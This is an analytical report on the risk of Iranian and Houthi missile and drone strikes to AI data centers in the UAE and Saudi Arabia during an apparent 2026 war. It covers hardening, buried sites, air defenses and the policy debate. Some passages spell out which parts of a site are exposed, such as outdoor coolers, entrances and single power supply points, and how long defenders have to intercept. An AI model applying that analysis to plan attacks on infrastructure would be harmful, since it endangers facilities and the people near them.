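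Jamming works better at small sites because a jammed drone that misses an isolated pair of buildings would probably come down in the desert rather than on another building.

### Concrete, screens and backup plant

Khazna cannot move or bury the two finished buildings, so hardening them means adding protection to the existing structures and equipment, starting with the outdoor transformers, pumps and coolers.

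A reinforced concrete wall stops fragments and some of the blast. A screen or cage placed several meters out can make a drone explode before it reaches the equipment. Close to a drone's 40 kg charge, doubling the distance cuts the peak pressure to around a fifth. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around many of its grid transformers since 2023, and the shelters have reportedly withstood drone hits. Coolers are harder to protect because a solid cover would block their airflow, so they can have screens and side walls but no roof.

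None of this would reliably stop a ballistic missile, which is much faster and carries far more explosive. A cruise missile falls in between, depending on its warhead. Against both types of missile, walls inside the building may help more than walls around it, because interior walls can keep a fire and the water used to fight it from spreading. Atalan's *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* lists stronger fire suppression and hardened power and cooling among the protections that Gulf data centers need.

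Estimates of the added cost vary widely. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, cite a figure of 5 to 7% for features such as perimeter walls and server protection, or $150 million to $210 million for a $3 billion building. Their source is Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof panels. Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* gives an expected 15 to 20% rise in the capital cost of new Gulf data centers since the strikes, though that figure probably covers more than concrete.

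Hardening that costs 5 to 7% of a building's value pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the whole building by that many percentage points over its life. Most drone hits would destroy only part of the building. If a typical hit destroyed a fifth of its value, hardening would have to prevent about one hit for every three or four buildings. Before 2026, few owners would have expected that many hits. For a site that Iran has threatened by name, expecting that many no longer seems unreasonable.

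Backup power and cooling help when an attack damages something outside the site, such as a power station or a gas plant. Marks argues that Gulf states should plan for this as they do for oil, with reserves measured in months and power stations that serve only the data centers. Running a gigawatt on diesel for 30 days, at 6 million liters a day, would take 180 million liters, or about 1.1 million barrels, and the tanks would need protection too. A dedicated gas-fired power station would avoid most of that storage, but it would give Iran another large and fairly fragile target.

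### How big underground data centers are now

Putting the servers underground gives much better protection. About a meter of reinforced concrete would probably stop a drone's warhead, but stopping a ballistic missile would take far more. The American GBU-28, a two-tonne bomb designed to reach bunkers, can penetrate about 30 meters of earth or 6 meters of concrete. Iran's missiles carry lighter warheads, most of which aren't built to reach bunkers, so servers under 50 meters of rock should survive a direct hit.

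Oracle has a data center at that depth in Jerusalem. The company's Israel manager told Scheer (2021) that the facility could take a direct missile hit and "the services will keep running". It has its own generators and is estimated to have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It occupies 14,000 square meters on four floors, beneath five levels of parking and a 17-story building, according to the trade publication DCD.

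The best-known example in Europe is Lefdal, a former mine on a Norwegian fjord. Its halls lie 700 meters inside a mountain, and the operator builds each one as a separate structure of 10 to 15 MW, according to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025). Oladimeji (2026) reported that Lefdal had 37 MW in operation and 43 MW under construction in March. Several American companies also use old or partly active mines, and Data Center Post describes three.

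| Site | Depth or cover | Size | Number needed for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal, Norway | 700 m inside a mountain | 37 MW operating | 27 |
| Lefdal with current construction | 700 m inside a mountain | 80 MW | 12.5 |
| Techtonic, Bet Shemesh, Israel | underground | 16 MW planned | 63 |
| Oracle, Jerusalem | about 50 m | 14,000 square meters | – |
| LightEdge, Kansas | 38 m | about 9,500 square meters | – |
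| Iron Mountain, Pennsylvania | 67 m | – | – |

Lefdal's owners have planned 200 MW on two levels of the mine and hope to add another 200 MW on a third. Even if they build all of it, a gigawatt would need two and a half sites of that size, and the full UAE plan would need more than twelve. No obvious physical limit prevents this, because an operator can repeat the same hall many times, but nobody has yet powered and cooled anything close to a gigawatt underground.

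The proposal to put only the most sensitive data inside mountains is much more modest. A site of a few tens of megawatts would be well within what Lefdal already handles. Putting military work there would also keep it out of the other sites, but it would make the mountain site easier to justify as a target.

### What has to stay on the surface

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a gigawatt of computing produces about a gigawatt of heat. The rock around a buried data center absorbs very little of it. Water has to carry the rest outside, and the flow required, in kilograms per second, is P/(cΔT), where P is the heat in watts, c is the heat capacity of water (about 4,200 joules per kilogram per degree) and ΔT is how much the water warms up. With a rise of 10°C, a 100 MW unit needs about 2.4 cubic meters of water per second. A gigawatt needs 24 cubic meters per second,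 enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes.

Lefdal uses cold fjord water for cooling. It has 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each on one level, and cooling a gigawatt would take 134 of them. Iron Mountain's Pennsylvania site uses an aquifer. Inland Abu Dhabi has no comparable source of cold water, so a buried site there would have to release its heat into the air.

Modern AI servers commonly use liquid cooling, which can run on fairly warm water and pass the heat to dry coolers, according to the engineering society ASHRAE. Dry coolers are large outdoor radiators with fans. They can't cool water below the temperature of the air, which can exceed 45°C in an Emirati summer, so the site would probably also need chillers on the hottest afternoons. The chillers could go underground, but their heat would still have to come out at the surface.

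A buried data center would therefore still have rows of coolers in the open, as well as air intakes and exhausts for its generators. Drones could hit these, but the owner would lose less than if they hit a data center above ground. If each cooler removed 1 MW of heat, a hit that wrecked five of them would reduce a 100 MW unit's cooling by 5%, and a spare row could replace them. The chips, which make up most of the building's value, would be safe as long as they shut down before they overheated.

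Transformers can go underground. When the Lefdal Mine Datacenter added 60 MW of power capacity, it put the transformers in separate halls deep in the mountain, partly to protect them from drones, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. But the entrances to a buried site remain exposed, as do the power lines and power stations that supply it. An attacker can collapse the entrances without reaching the halls behind them, as Israel did at some of Iran's underground missile bases in June 2025.

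### Flat desert and exposed mountains

Most of the UAE is flat desert, where builders can't tunnel sideways under a ridge as they can in Norway. They would have to dig a deep pit, build in it and cover it over, or build near the surface and pile earth on top. Near the Abu Dhabi coast, salty groundwater often lies only a few meters down, so a deep site would need heavy waterproofing and constant pumping. A shallow building under several meters of concrete and earth would be cheaper and stop drones, but perhaps not a ballistic missile.

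The UAE's mountains, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah in the north and north-east, have plenty of rock in which to bury servers. Seawater off Fujairah could provide some of the cooling that Lefdal gets from its fjord, although it is much warmer. But the mountains are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, and parts of Ras Al Khaimah are only about 100 km from the Iranian island of Qeshm. A ballistic missile could cover that distance in about 2.4 minutes and a drone in about 33 minutes. The short warning time matters for people and equipment outside, though not for servers deep in the rock.

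Burying a data center is expensive, though less so when compared with the cost of its chips. Larry Hall, whose company, Survival Condo, sells bunkers, estimates that an underground, nuclear-hardened data center in the United States would cost more than $2,000 per square foot, twice the cost of building above ground (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). He said construction in the Middle East could cost more, depending on the terrain.

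If a 100 MW unit needed 300,000 square feet, the bunker would cost $600 million at Hall's price, or $300 million more than a surface building. The extra $300 million is 10% of the $3 billion cost of a finished building at the campus, not much above the 5 to 7% quoted for hardening. The estimate leaves out the longer pipes, the extra pumping and the difficulty of repairs in a confined space.

The delay may matter more than the expense. Hall expects an underground facility to take more than three years, about twice as long as Khazna needed for its first two buildings. The chips will be out of date within a few years of opening, so the cavern also has to suit machines that nobody has designed yet. Lefdal is already preparing wider doors and stronger floors for racks that may arrive in one piece, measure 6 meters by 3 and weigh about 16 tonnes.

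An analyst quoted by il Giornale predicted that the Gulf's next construction boom would be underground. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reported that Dubai was also considering buried fuel storage at its new main airport. Fuel tanks are much easier to bury than data centres because they produce no heat and don't need replacing every five years.

### Who would own the interceptors

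Neither the UAE nor G42 has said who would own the campus's air defenses or decide when to fire them. Marks argues that a campus should have dedicated defenses like those Gulf states already place around oil and water plants. In March he asked whether those defenses covered data centers or whether governments still treated the centers as commercial property. Atalan calls for clearer coordination with the air defense authorities.

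The armed forces would almost certainly control any air defense missiles, because the first site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base and a crew with about a minute to decide must know which aircraft are friendly. Guns and jammers raise similar problems, since jamming satellite navigation can also disrupt nearby aircraft and phones. A company could more easily run cameras, radars and nets, and pass what it detects to the military. In late 2025, Ukraine began letting companies form their own air defense groups under air force control, which is a possible model for guns. Company and state are even less separate in the UAE, where the national security adviser controls G42.

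Defending the campus would draw on national stocks for some weapons but not others. Guns, ammunition and the small drones that ram other drones, which Ukraine builds for a few thousand dollars each, are supplied separately from Patriot interceptors. A campus could buy enough of these to deal with many drone attacks without taking anything from the defense of Abu Dhabi city. The UAE would still need to find and train the crews.

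A Patriot battery to defend the campus against ballistic missiles costs around $1 billion with its missiles. That is affordable next to a $30 billion cluster, but the interceptors are scarce. Until deliveries catch up, a battery assigned to the campus would have to be taken from somewhere else, and spreading the campus over five sites would make that choice harder.

Air defenses can also attract fire. A missile launcher or a gun is a military objective, so Iran could lawfully attack it if the expected civilian harm was not excessive. Patriot launchers can be several kilometers from the buildings they protect, but guns have to be much closer, which would put a lawful target near the chips.

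## The Saudi campuses: more distance, attack from two sides

The UAE is too small to put any data centers far from Iran. Saudi Arabia is about 25 times larger, and one of its AI sites, on the northern Red Sea coast, is roughly 1,200 km from Iran. But the country is also at war with the Houthis and plans to put most of its computing on a single campus outside Riyadh.

### Riyadh, Dammam and the Red Sea

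Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* that Humain still considered its targets of 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034 on track despite the war. Saudi Arabia's data centers had a combined capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, about a quarter of Humain's 2030 target.

The largest site is at Al-Saad, on the east side of Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders infrastructure for 6GW data centre campus* (2026) describes six 1 GW plots on 24 square kilometers. MEED Projects' *Humain* values the work at $47.9 billion and lists a completion date of November 2029, years before Humain itself expects to have 6 GW. That is $8 billion per gigawatt, too little to include the chips, so the date probably refers to buildings and utilities at most.

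Little of the campus exists yet. By late September Humain had chosen a contractor for the site's infrastructure, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). In October it invited bids for a 100 MW data center there, with an option to double it. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts that contract at about $1 billion.

Humain planned a data center in Dammam, on the Gulf coast of the Eastern Province. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) reported that this site and one in Riyadh would open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW at first. It is unclear how much of that is running. Google has had a cloud region in Dammam since 2023.

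The Red Sea site is at Oxagon, the industrial port of the NEOM development in the far north-west. Humain and DataVolt, a Saudi developer, are building the first 100 MW there, due in 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*. This is part of a 360 MW phase of a planned 1.5 GW campus.

| Site | Planned power | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Saad, east Riyadh | 6 GW | Infrastructure contractor chosen, bids invited for 100 MW |
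| Riyadh and Dammam, first sites | up to 100 MW at first | Due in mid-2026, current capacity unclear |
| Oxagon, Red Sea | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction |

Many of the partners' plans have no named site. Humain signed a framework agreement with Elon Musk's xAI on 19 November 2025 for a data center of about 500 MW (Parvathy S, *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*). The chipmaker AMD said it would deploy another 500 MW over five years. Blackstone's data center company, AirTrunk, agreed with Humain on an initial investment of about $3 billion (Bloomberg, *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal*, 2025).

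In 2024 Amazon pledged $5.3 billion for a Saudi cloud region that it intended to open in 2026. It also agreed with Humain to install up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh. The full 150,000 would draw about 300 MW at 2 kW each.

### How much time the distance buys

Dammam is about 240 km from the Iranian port of Dayyer, so it is hardly farther from Iran than Abu Dhabi. Oxagon is the farthest of the three Saudi locations from both Iran and Saada, the Houthi heartland. The last two columns below show how long a ballistic missile stays within reach of each defensive layer as it descends, assuming the most efficient arc and no air resistance.

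| Route | Distance | Drone flight | Ballistic missile flight | In THAAD's band, 150 to 40 km | Last 20 km of height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran to Dammam | 240 km | 1 h 20 min | 3.7 min | 64 s | 20 s |
| Iran to Riyadh | 600 km | 3 h 20 min | 5.8 min | 150 s | 12 s |
| Saada to Riyadh | 900 km | 5 h | 7.1 min | 71 s | 10 s |
| Iran to Oxagon | 1,200 km | 6 h 40 min | 8.2 min | 55 s | 8 s |
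| Saada to Dammam | 1,200 km | 6 h 40 min | 8.2 min | 55 s | 8 s |
| Saada to Oxagon | 1,450 km | 8 h 3 min | 9.1 min | 48 s | 8 s |

Total warning time rises with distance, but the time THAAD has to intercept does not always rise with it. A missile fired at Dammam or Abu Dhabi from the nearest coast soon drops below THAAD's minimum altitude. One fired at Riyadh falls slowly through the whole band of altitudes where THAAD can intercept. Missiles from farther away are already moving fast when they enter that band, so they spend less time in it.

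Suppose a THAAD crew needs 75 seconds to fire, check the result and fire again, and each attempt has an 80% chance of success. Over Riyadh, the crew would get two attempts at each Iranian missile, and 4% of them would get through. On every other route in the table, it would get one attempt, and 20% would get through. Riyadh's distance from Iran is close to ideal for this defense, but the advantage largely disappears against missiles from Yemen. Saudi Arabia also has few THAAD batteries. It ordered seven, and the first entered service only in July 2025.

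Patriot crews do worse as range increases, with 20 seconds over Dammam and eight over Oxagon.

Distance helps most against drones. A drone takes two hours longer to fly from Iran to Riyadh than to Dammam, and it spends much of that time over Saudi land, where ground radars and spotters can track it. A fighter that needed five minutes per drone could intercept 24 more in those two hours, as long as its fuel and rockets lasted. The defenders still have to find the drones first, and at Abqaiq in 2019 they wasted nearly all of the flight time.

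Having enemies on two sides cancels part of the benefit of distance. From Riyadh, the directions to the nearest Iranian coast and to Saada are about 145 degrees apart, and from Dammam about 165, so both cities, like Abu Dhabi, need radars facing each way. From Oxagon the two directions are only about 85 degrees apart, and one well-placed radar could cover both.

Distance also does not protect the water and power supplies a campus depends on. Riyadh gets most of its drinking water by pipeline from desalination plants on the Gulf coast, and much of the gas for its power stations comes from the Eastern Province. A strike near Dammam could disrupt operations at Al-Saad, 400 km inland. Plans for the campus include a single 2,000 MVA bulk supply point, which can deliver at most 2 GW. Unless Humain adds others, damage to that supply point could shut down a third of the full campus, or all of its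 early buildings.

### What Iran hit in the spring

Iran began firing at Saudi Arabia on 28 February, the first day of the war. Saudi forces intercepted missiles aimed at Riyadh's airport and at Prince Sultan Air Base, about 110 km south-east of the capital, and residents heard loud explosions in the east of the city, the same side as Al-Saad. Missiles from Iran approach Riyadh from the north-east, and debris tends to land short of the target, so some wreckage from attacks on the city could come down near the campus.

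The Ras Tanura refinery, on the Gulf coast north of Dammam, can process more than half a million barrels a day. Defenders shot down two drones heading for it in early March, but debris started a small fire and Aramco shut the plant. A projectile hit the site again on 4 March. The refinery did not reopen until 13 March, although the damage appears to have been limited. A small fire also shut a large plant at Ruwais in the UAE.

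Two drones hit the US embassy in Riyadh. A strike on a residential building in Al-Kharj, near Prince Sultan Air Base, killed two foreign workers. The IRGC said it had been aiming at radars.

The air base suffered most. Iranian missiles damaged five American refueling planes there by mid-March. Later that month, a strike destroyed at least one other refueling plane and an E-3 Sentry radar aircraft. Iranian attacks wounded 29 American troops at the base in about a week.

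Iran's attacks also reached the Red Sea coast. On 19 March a drone came down at the SAMREF refinery in Yanbu, and a Greek Patriot crew stationed in Saudi Arabia shot down two ballistic missiles aimed at refineries. Yanbu is more than 1,200 km from Iran, about as far as Oxagon, the most distant Saudi AI site. Iran evidently has weapons that can reach Oxagon, though it fired few of them that far.

### The Saudi figures and the data centers

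The Saudi defense ministry mostly announced interceptions one by one, so adding up its statements would give only a minimum for what it shot down. It did not publish daily totals like those used to calculate a leak-through rate for the UAE's first 11 days. Some statements are also ambiguous. On 22 March Iran fired three ballistic missiles at Riyadh, and two fell in an uninhabited area. Air defense crews may have tried to intercept those two and missed, or let them fall to save interceptors.

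The leaked assessment of the later Houthi attacks is more useful. It found that about 9% of drones and missiles got through, but it doesn't separate the two. No such rate exists for Iranian ballistic missiles over Riyadh, which is the figure an investor in Al-Saad would most want to know.

No Iranian hit on a Saudi data center has been confirmed. Iran could have chosen American sites there, as Google was in Dammam and Oracle had cloud regions in Jeddah and Riyadh. It may have preferred to hit Amazon, whose Saudi region had not opened. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) says G42 was one of two non-American companies on the IRGC's target list. The other was also based in the UAE, so Saudi Arabia's Humain seems to have been left off.

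That omission fits poorly with the article's argument that Gulf data centers became targets because their governments chose American technology over Chinese and the US military then used it. Humain and G42 both gave up Huawei equipment for the same chips. A likelier explanation is that G42 had a famous campus under construction, while Humain had mostly announcements.

Being left off one list gives the Saudi campuses little protection. In October, Iranian state television's *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (Press TV, 2026) warned that further American attacks could endanger US data centers, AI facilities and undersea cables across the region, and it made no exception for Saudi Arabia.

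*Fierce revenge* (2026), published by Bankingnews.gr on 5 December, makes a more recent but doubtful claim in its headline that the Houthis struck "Google sites" in the kingdom. The claim is unconfirmed, and the article's summary mentions Google's data centers only in a list of things facing higher costs. If the report is right, the strike would be the first known Houthi attack on a data center.

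### Why Iran hit the UAE harder

Iranian strikes killed three civilians in Saudi Arabia and injured 23. In the UAE, which has less than a third of Saudi Arabia's population, ten civilians had died and 230 people had been injured by 10 May.

Distance partly explains this for Riyadh, but not why the Eastern Province also came under fairly light attack. Dammam is about as close to Iran as Abu Dhabi is, and the province holds most of the kingdom's oil industry. Iran could have fired far more at the province than it did.

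Politics probably explains more. Saudi Arabia, unlike the UAE, has no diplomatic relations with Israel, and it had restored relations with Iran in 2023. Iran also had reason to keep its larger Arab neighbor from openly joining the war. This explanation has a weakness too, because Saudi aircraft, like the UAE's, secretly bombed Iranian launch sites during the war.

Pakistan signed a mutual defense agreement with Saudi Arabia in September 2025, and its foreign minister said he had reminded Iran of it. The warning did not stop the attacks, but it might have limited them.

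The UAE also offered Iran better targets than Saudi Arabia did. Its airports, hotels, ports and foreign companies are close together on a short coast, and a few drones over Dubai could frighten investors around the world. If this was Iran's reasoning, a 6 GW campus full of American chips would make Saudi Arabia a more attractive target than it was in 2026.

The gap may look wider than it was, because the UAE published far more about what Iran fired at it. Judging by the casualty figures, some of the gap is probably real, and target choice and politics together explain it better than geography does. Both target choice and politics are likely to change over the life of a campus.

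### Houthi missiles and Humain's owners

Since July the comparison has reversed. The UAE has faced comparatively few attacks, while the Houthis have attacked Saudi Arabia almost daily, and Riyadh has become a regular target.

Saudi forces shot down three cruise missiles heading for Riyadh on 11 November (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saudi Air Defenses Destroy Three Cruise Missiles and Two Drones*, 2026). On 15 November they stopped two ballistic missiles there and three drones in the Eastern Province (Al-Monitor, *Saudi-led coalition intercepts missiles towards Riyadh, drones in Eastern Province*, 2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia intercepts wave of retaliatory Houthi attacks* (2026) reported two more ballistic missiles at Riyadh on 26 November, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Coalition Destroys Houthi Missiles Launched at Southern Region and Riyadh* (2026) reported another cruise missile on 28 November. With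 the attacks of 8 and 29 November, that makes at least seven ballistic and four cruise missiles fired at Riyadh in three weeks.

Those are only the ones the Saudis say they shot down, and even interceptions caused injuries and damage. Interceptions hurt several people in Riyadh in mid-October, according to Arab News' *Several injured in Riyadh from Houthi missiles interceptions, Saudi Aramco building targeted* (2026). On 8 November the defenders reported stopping both missiles, but an Aramco tower in the King Abdullah Financial District was damaged. The energy ministry blamed falling debris, according to Egypt Independent's *Building owned by Saudi oil giant damaged in missile attack* (2026). A witness quoted in The Straits Times' *Riyadh financial district targeted, Aramco tower damaged* (2026) described damage to several floors.

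Later that month a Houthi strike damaged the nearby tower of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund that founded Humain, according to The National's *Saudi wealth fund PIF's tower in Riyadh damaged by Houthi strike* (2026). Aramco owns the other 49% of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Within two weeks, buildings belonging to both of Humain's owners had been damaged. The Houthis have not named Humain as a target, but they already treat Aramco's property as a legitimate one and could easily add Humain.

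The financial district covers about 1.6 square kilometers. Al-Saad is 15 times larger, although most of it is still empty ground.

### Building on regardless

Humain signed a loan deal in Riyadh on the same day as the attack on the Aramco tower. Nexithon Technologies reports that a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, of which $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW. The other $293 million is for chips that would draw only 25 MW.

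Building the grid first is mainly a way to avoid waiting for power later, but it also limits the value of what a strike could destroy, because substations are much cheaper than the chips they will supply. If the war drags on, Humain can hold back its chip orders, and the substations it has paid for will still be useful.

The Saudi campuses still have customers. In late October, less than two weeks after the deadliest attack on Riyadh's airport, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW of the new capacity was for an unnamed American customer. Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026) reports that DataVolt is trying to finish its $1 billion NEOM data center on the Red Sea faster than planned and sell computing abroad.

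Money is tighter. PIF wants its companies to rely on it less, and Hancock reports that Humain is preparing to list on the stock market by 2029 and seeking $2.5 billion from investors for data centers. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimates that the kingdom's AI and cloud plans need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, even if companies build only half of what they have announced. Anyone lending that much will want the data centers to have long-term customers, and those customers will ask about the risk of missile attacks.

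Chip supply is another disadvantage. The United States lets G42 buy advanced chips without a license until 2027, but it has not given Saudi Arabia the same status. After a strike, Humain might have to wait longer than G42 for permission to replace the chips it lost.

Humain has announced no war-related change of site or design. The infrastructure tender, issued in May, four weeks after the ceasefire, includes underground cables and fire protection but no blast walls, buried halls or air defenses. The government might keep such measures secret, and most of them would not appear in a tender for roads and pipes. Still, the UAE is considering all three. In June, a commentary in Arab News said that planners across the Gulf had largely left data infrastructure out of their thinking about geopolitical risk.

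### Is a bigger country safer?

Saudi companies have said surprisingly little about the kingdom's size as protection. The case for investment that Hancock describes is based on cheap power, government demand and rules that keep data in the country, and doesn't mention distance from Iran. That may be sensible marketing when missiles are landing in Riyadh, but the kingdom's size offers some advantages.

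The best option is a distant backup inside the country, for which the UAE has no comparable site. Oxagon is about 1,150 km from Riyadh, and a round trip through fiber can take roughly 12 milliseconds. A Saudi ministry whose data must stay in the kingdom could keep a second copy of its systems there, far outside the area of any single raid on the capital.

Oxagon is also easier to supply, because ships can reach it from the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal without passing the Strait of Hormuz or the Bab al-Mandab. But it is still within Houthi range. The drones that hit Eilat in 2025 flew about 200 km farther than they would have needed to reach Oxagon.

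However, Humain's plans make little use of the space. Al-Saad accounts for 6 GW of the 7.5 GW planned there and at Oxagon, so an attack or grid failure that shut down all of Al-Saad would remove 80% of that capacity. If the UAE spread its campus evenly over five sites, losing one would remove 20%. Al-Saad would also be denser than the original plan for the Abu Dhabi campus, with 250 MW per square kilometer compared with roughly 190 MW.

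A larger country also takes more weapons to defend. Saudi air-defense batteries already have to cover Riyadh, the oil plants of the Eastern Province, the Red Sea refineries and the southern border against attackers on two sides. Each new campus adds another site to defend. Oxagon, the safest of the three locations by distance, is too far from the others to share their short-range defenses or Patriots.

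For now, Al-Saad is probably a worse place for a working cluster than its distance from Iran suggests, because the Houthis are firing at Riyadh and nobody knows when they will stop. If that war ended, Riyadh would be clearly safer than Abu Dhabi from drones and somewhat safer from ballistic missiles. Oxagon appears safer than Riyadh, but its first 100 MW won't be ready until 2028.

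## The argument over placing frontier compute in the Gulf

The Gulf campuses depend on American chips, so much of the argument over whether to build them has taken place in Washington. In 2025 it was mainly about China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "actively seeking indirect access to our top tech", according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site.

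A few people also warned of the danger of attack. Marks recalls that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Chris Chivvis warned in The Washington Post that drones made the UAE and Saudi Arabia dangerous places for critical data centers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, argued that the United States had escaped its dependence on the region's oil and should not become similarly dependent on it for AI. The Cipher Brief's *Security will be a critical aspect of new AI center* noted Iran's long record of attacking the UAE and suggested that the Houthis might try to hit the new campus.

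These warnings had little visible effect on the chip agreements. The first sales carried conditions about investment pledges, security and reporting, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The article mentions no requirement for air defenses or a backup site.

The strikes on Amazon drew wide attention to a danger that Winter-Levy and Chivvis had already raised. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said the war had exposed AI infrastructure to a degree few would have thought possible a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*. Soliman (2026), in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, describes how quickly Washington came to see the Gulf plans as a strategic miscalculation and to propose moving the work somewhere safer.

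Governments changed their methods more than their goals. Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari (2026), in *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, attributed the UAE's plan to disperse and partly bury its campus directly to the war. The US government, by contrast, gave the UAE the same access to advanced chips as long-standing NATO allies on 14 July, less than a week after the ceasefire collapsed.

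### Keep building

Soliman makes the fullest case for continuing to place frontier compute in the Gulf. He argues that the region's money, energy and location are the same as before the war, and that air defenses stopped about 95% of what Iran fired.

Gulf sovereign funds will spend $30 billion to $50 billion on a single gigawatt of data center capacity and can wait decades for a return, which few other investors would do. Their wealth is a good reason to expect more data centers, but it doesn't settle where to build them, because the money can also go abroad. G42 had already built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, recently put more money into a data center in Paris.

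Energy is a better argument than money for placing compute in the Gulf, because electricity is much harder to export. Soliman concedes that wider attacks on power stations could weaken this argument.

His third point is distance to users. A round trip over the network between the Gulf and South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. The difference matters for some services, such as live voice translation, but hardly for a chatbot. A data center in India would be closer to Indian users than one in Abu Dhabi.

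Soliman adds that countries under threat often invest more in strategic industries, and gives Ukraine's defense industry as an example. The comparison fits G42 and Humain better than their American customers, because Ukrainian companies were defending their own country but OpenAI can rent chips elsewhere.

CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* cites lighter regulation as another advantage. The Emirati and Saudi governments have proposed "digital embassies", which would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the Gulf under their home countries' laws.

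Gulf officials and investors sound as committed as ever. In May Yousef al-Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said of American technology that "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it". G42 said its "conviction has only deepened", and Tara Davies of the investment firm KKR called the business "a game that lasts decades".

Sebastian Sons of CARPO, a German think tank, said in DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) that the UAE had invested too much to turn back. He is probably right that the UAE will continue, but the money it has already spent doesn't make new data centers safer.

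### Keep frontier compute out of range

In *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) quotes Winter-Levy calling the strikes "a harbinger of what's to come". On this view, it is unwise to put a frontier cluster near an enemy, because the cluster costs tens of billions of dollars, it can't move, and an attacker can take it offline by breaking its chillers. Winter-Levy also expects such attacks to spread beyond the Middle East, so moving a campus away from Iran would reduce the danger without removing it.

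Just Security criticizes the July chip rule for encouraging companies to build critical infrastructure "on a geopolitical fault line". It also makes an economic argument. Two of the article's writers had published a model of data center costs, in which connecting a 100 MW data center before the war took an average of about 22 months in the UAE and about 24 in the United States. Despite the Gulf's reputation for speed, the difference was only about two months.

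To account for war, the model then adds a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs other than computer equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost each year. The delay lengthens construction in the UAE from 22 months to 28, four months longer than in the United States. Together these assumptions are likely to push returns in the UAE below those in the United States, even if no missile hits the site.

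This result depends on the delay, and construction in Abu Dhabi has stayed fairly close to schedule, with the first two buildings only a few months late. But the insurance assumption looks too favorable to the Gulf.

The article also warns that skilled workers may leave. It cites an estimate that only about 15% of AI specialists in the UAE were educated in the country where they work, compared with nearly 70% of those in the United States. People who moved to Abu Dhabi for a job can move again, but a campus needs engineers who will stay through repeated alarms.

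Moving a site would put its chips out of range of most of Iran's weapons, though it would not remove the American and military connections that Responsible Statecraft blames for the attacks.

### Build on conditions

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines which kinds of computing the United States should allow in which countries, and on what terms. Inference works better near its users. Training can run almost anywhere, so an owner gains less by doing it in a dangerous place. A large training cluster would also take a long time to replace.

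The paper is the first in a nine-month project that Google's charitable arm helps to fund, and it doesn't yet set a limit on what compute the Gulf should host. But its reasoning leads fairly naturally to one form of conditional support, in which the Gulf would host inference for its own region and irreplaceable training clusters would go elsewhere.

That rule would be hard to enforce because the same chips can do both jobs, and an operator can switch many of them from serving users to training without changing the building. Brookings also counts inference used in research as part of developing frontier models. A limit on the share of a company's chips within range would be easier to check. If a company kept a tenth of its chips in the Gulf, losing all of them would hurt, but it could continue its most important work on the rest.

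Losing regional inference could also have serious consequences for the region itself. A rule that protects American training could still leave Abu Dhabi's residents dependent on a vulnerable data center. Marks describes TAMM, an Abu Dhabi government platform that handles licenses, health care, fines and other services, and has cut offline dealings with the government by 90%. He wants essential services to keep backups that don't use AI, and contracts that let critical systems move to an allied country within minutes.

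Atalan would allow large projects if Gulf governments harden them, treat them as critical infrastructure and secure backup capacity abroad, for which he suggests the United States, India, Singapore, Turkey and parts of Europe. He also wants Gulf states to back one another up. That arrangement would help after a fire or a strike in one country, but in March 2026 Iran was attacking all the likely hosts at once.

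Soliman's conditions bring him close to this position. He opposes concentrating gigawatts in one "target-rich" cluster and wants protection built in from the start. Applied strictly, these conditions would rule out the original 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and Humain's 6 GW plan at Al-Saad. Soliman and Atalan therefore differ less in practice than their conclusions suggest. They disagree with Winter-Levy mainly about whether protection and backups can make the remaining risk acceptable.

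### When 95% is good enough

Soliman reports that Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, and that 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones hit something. He concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible".

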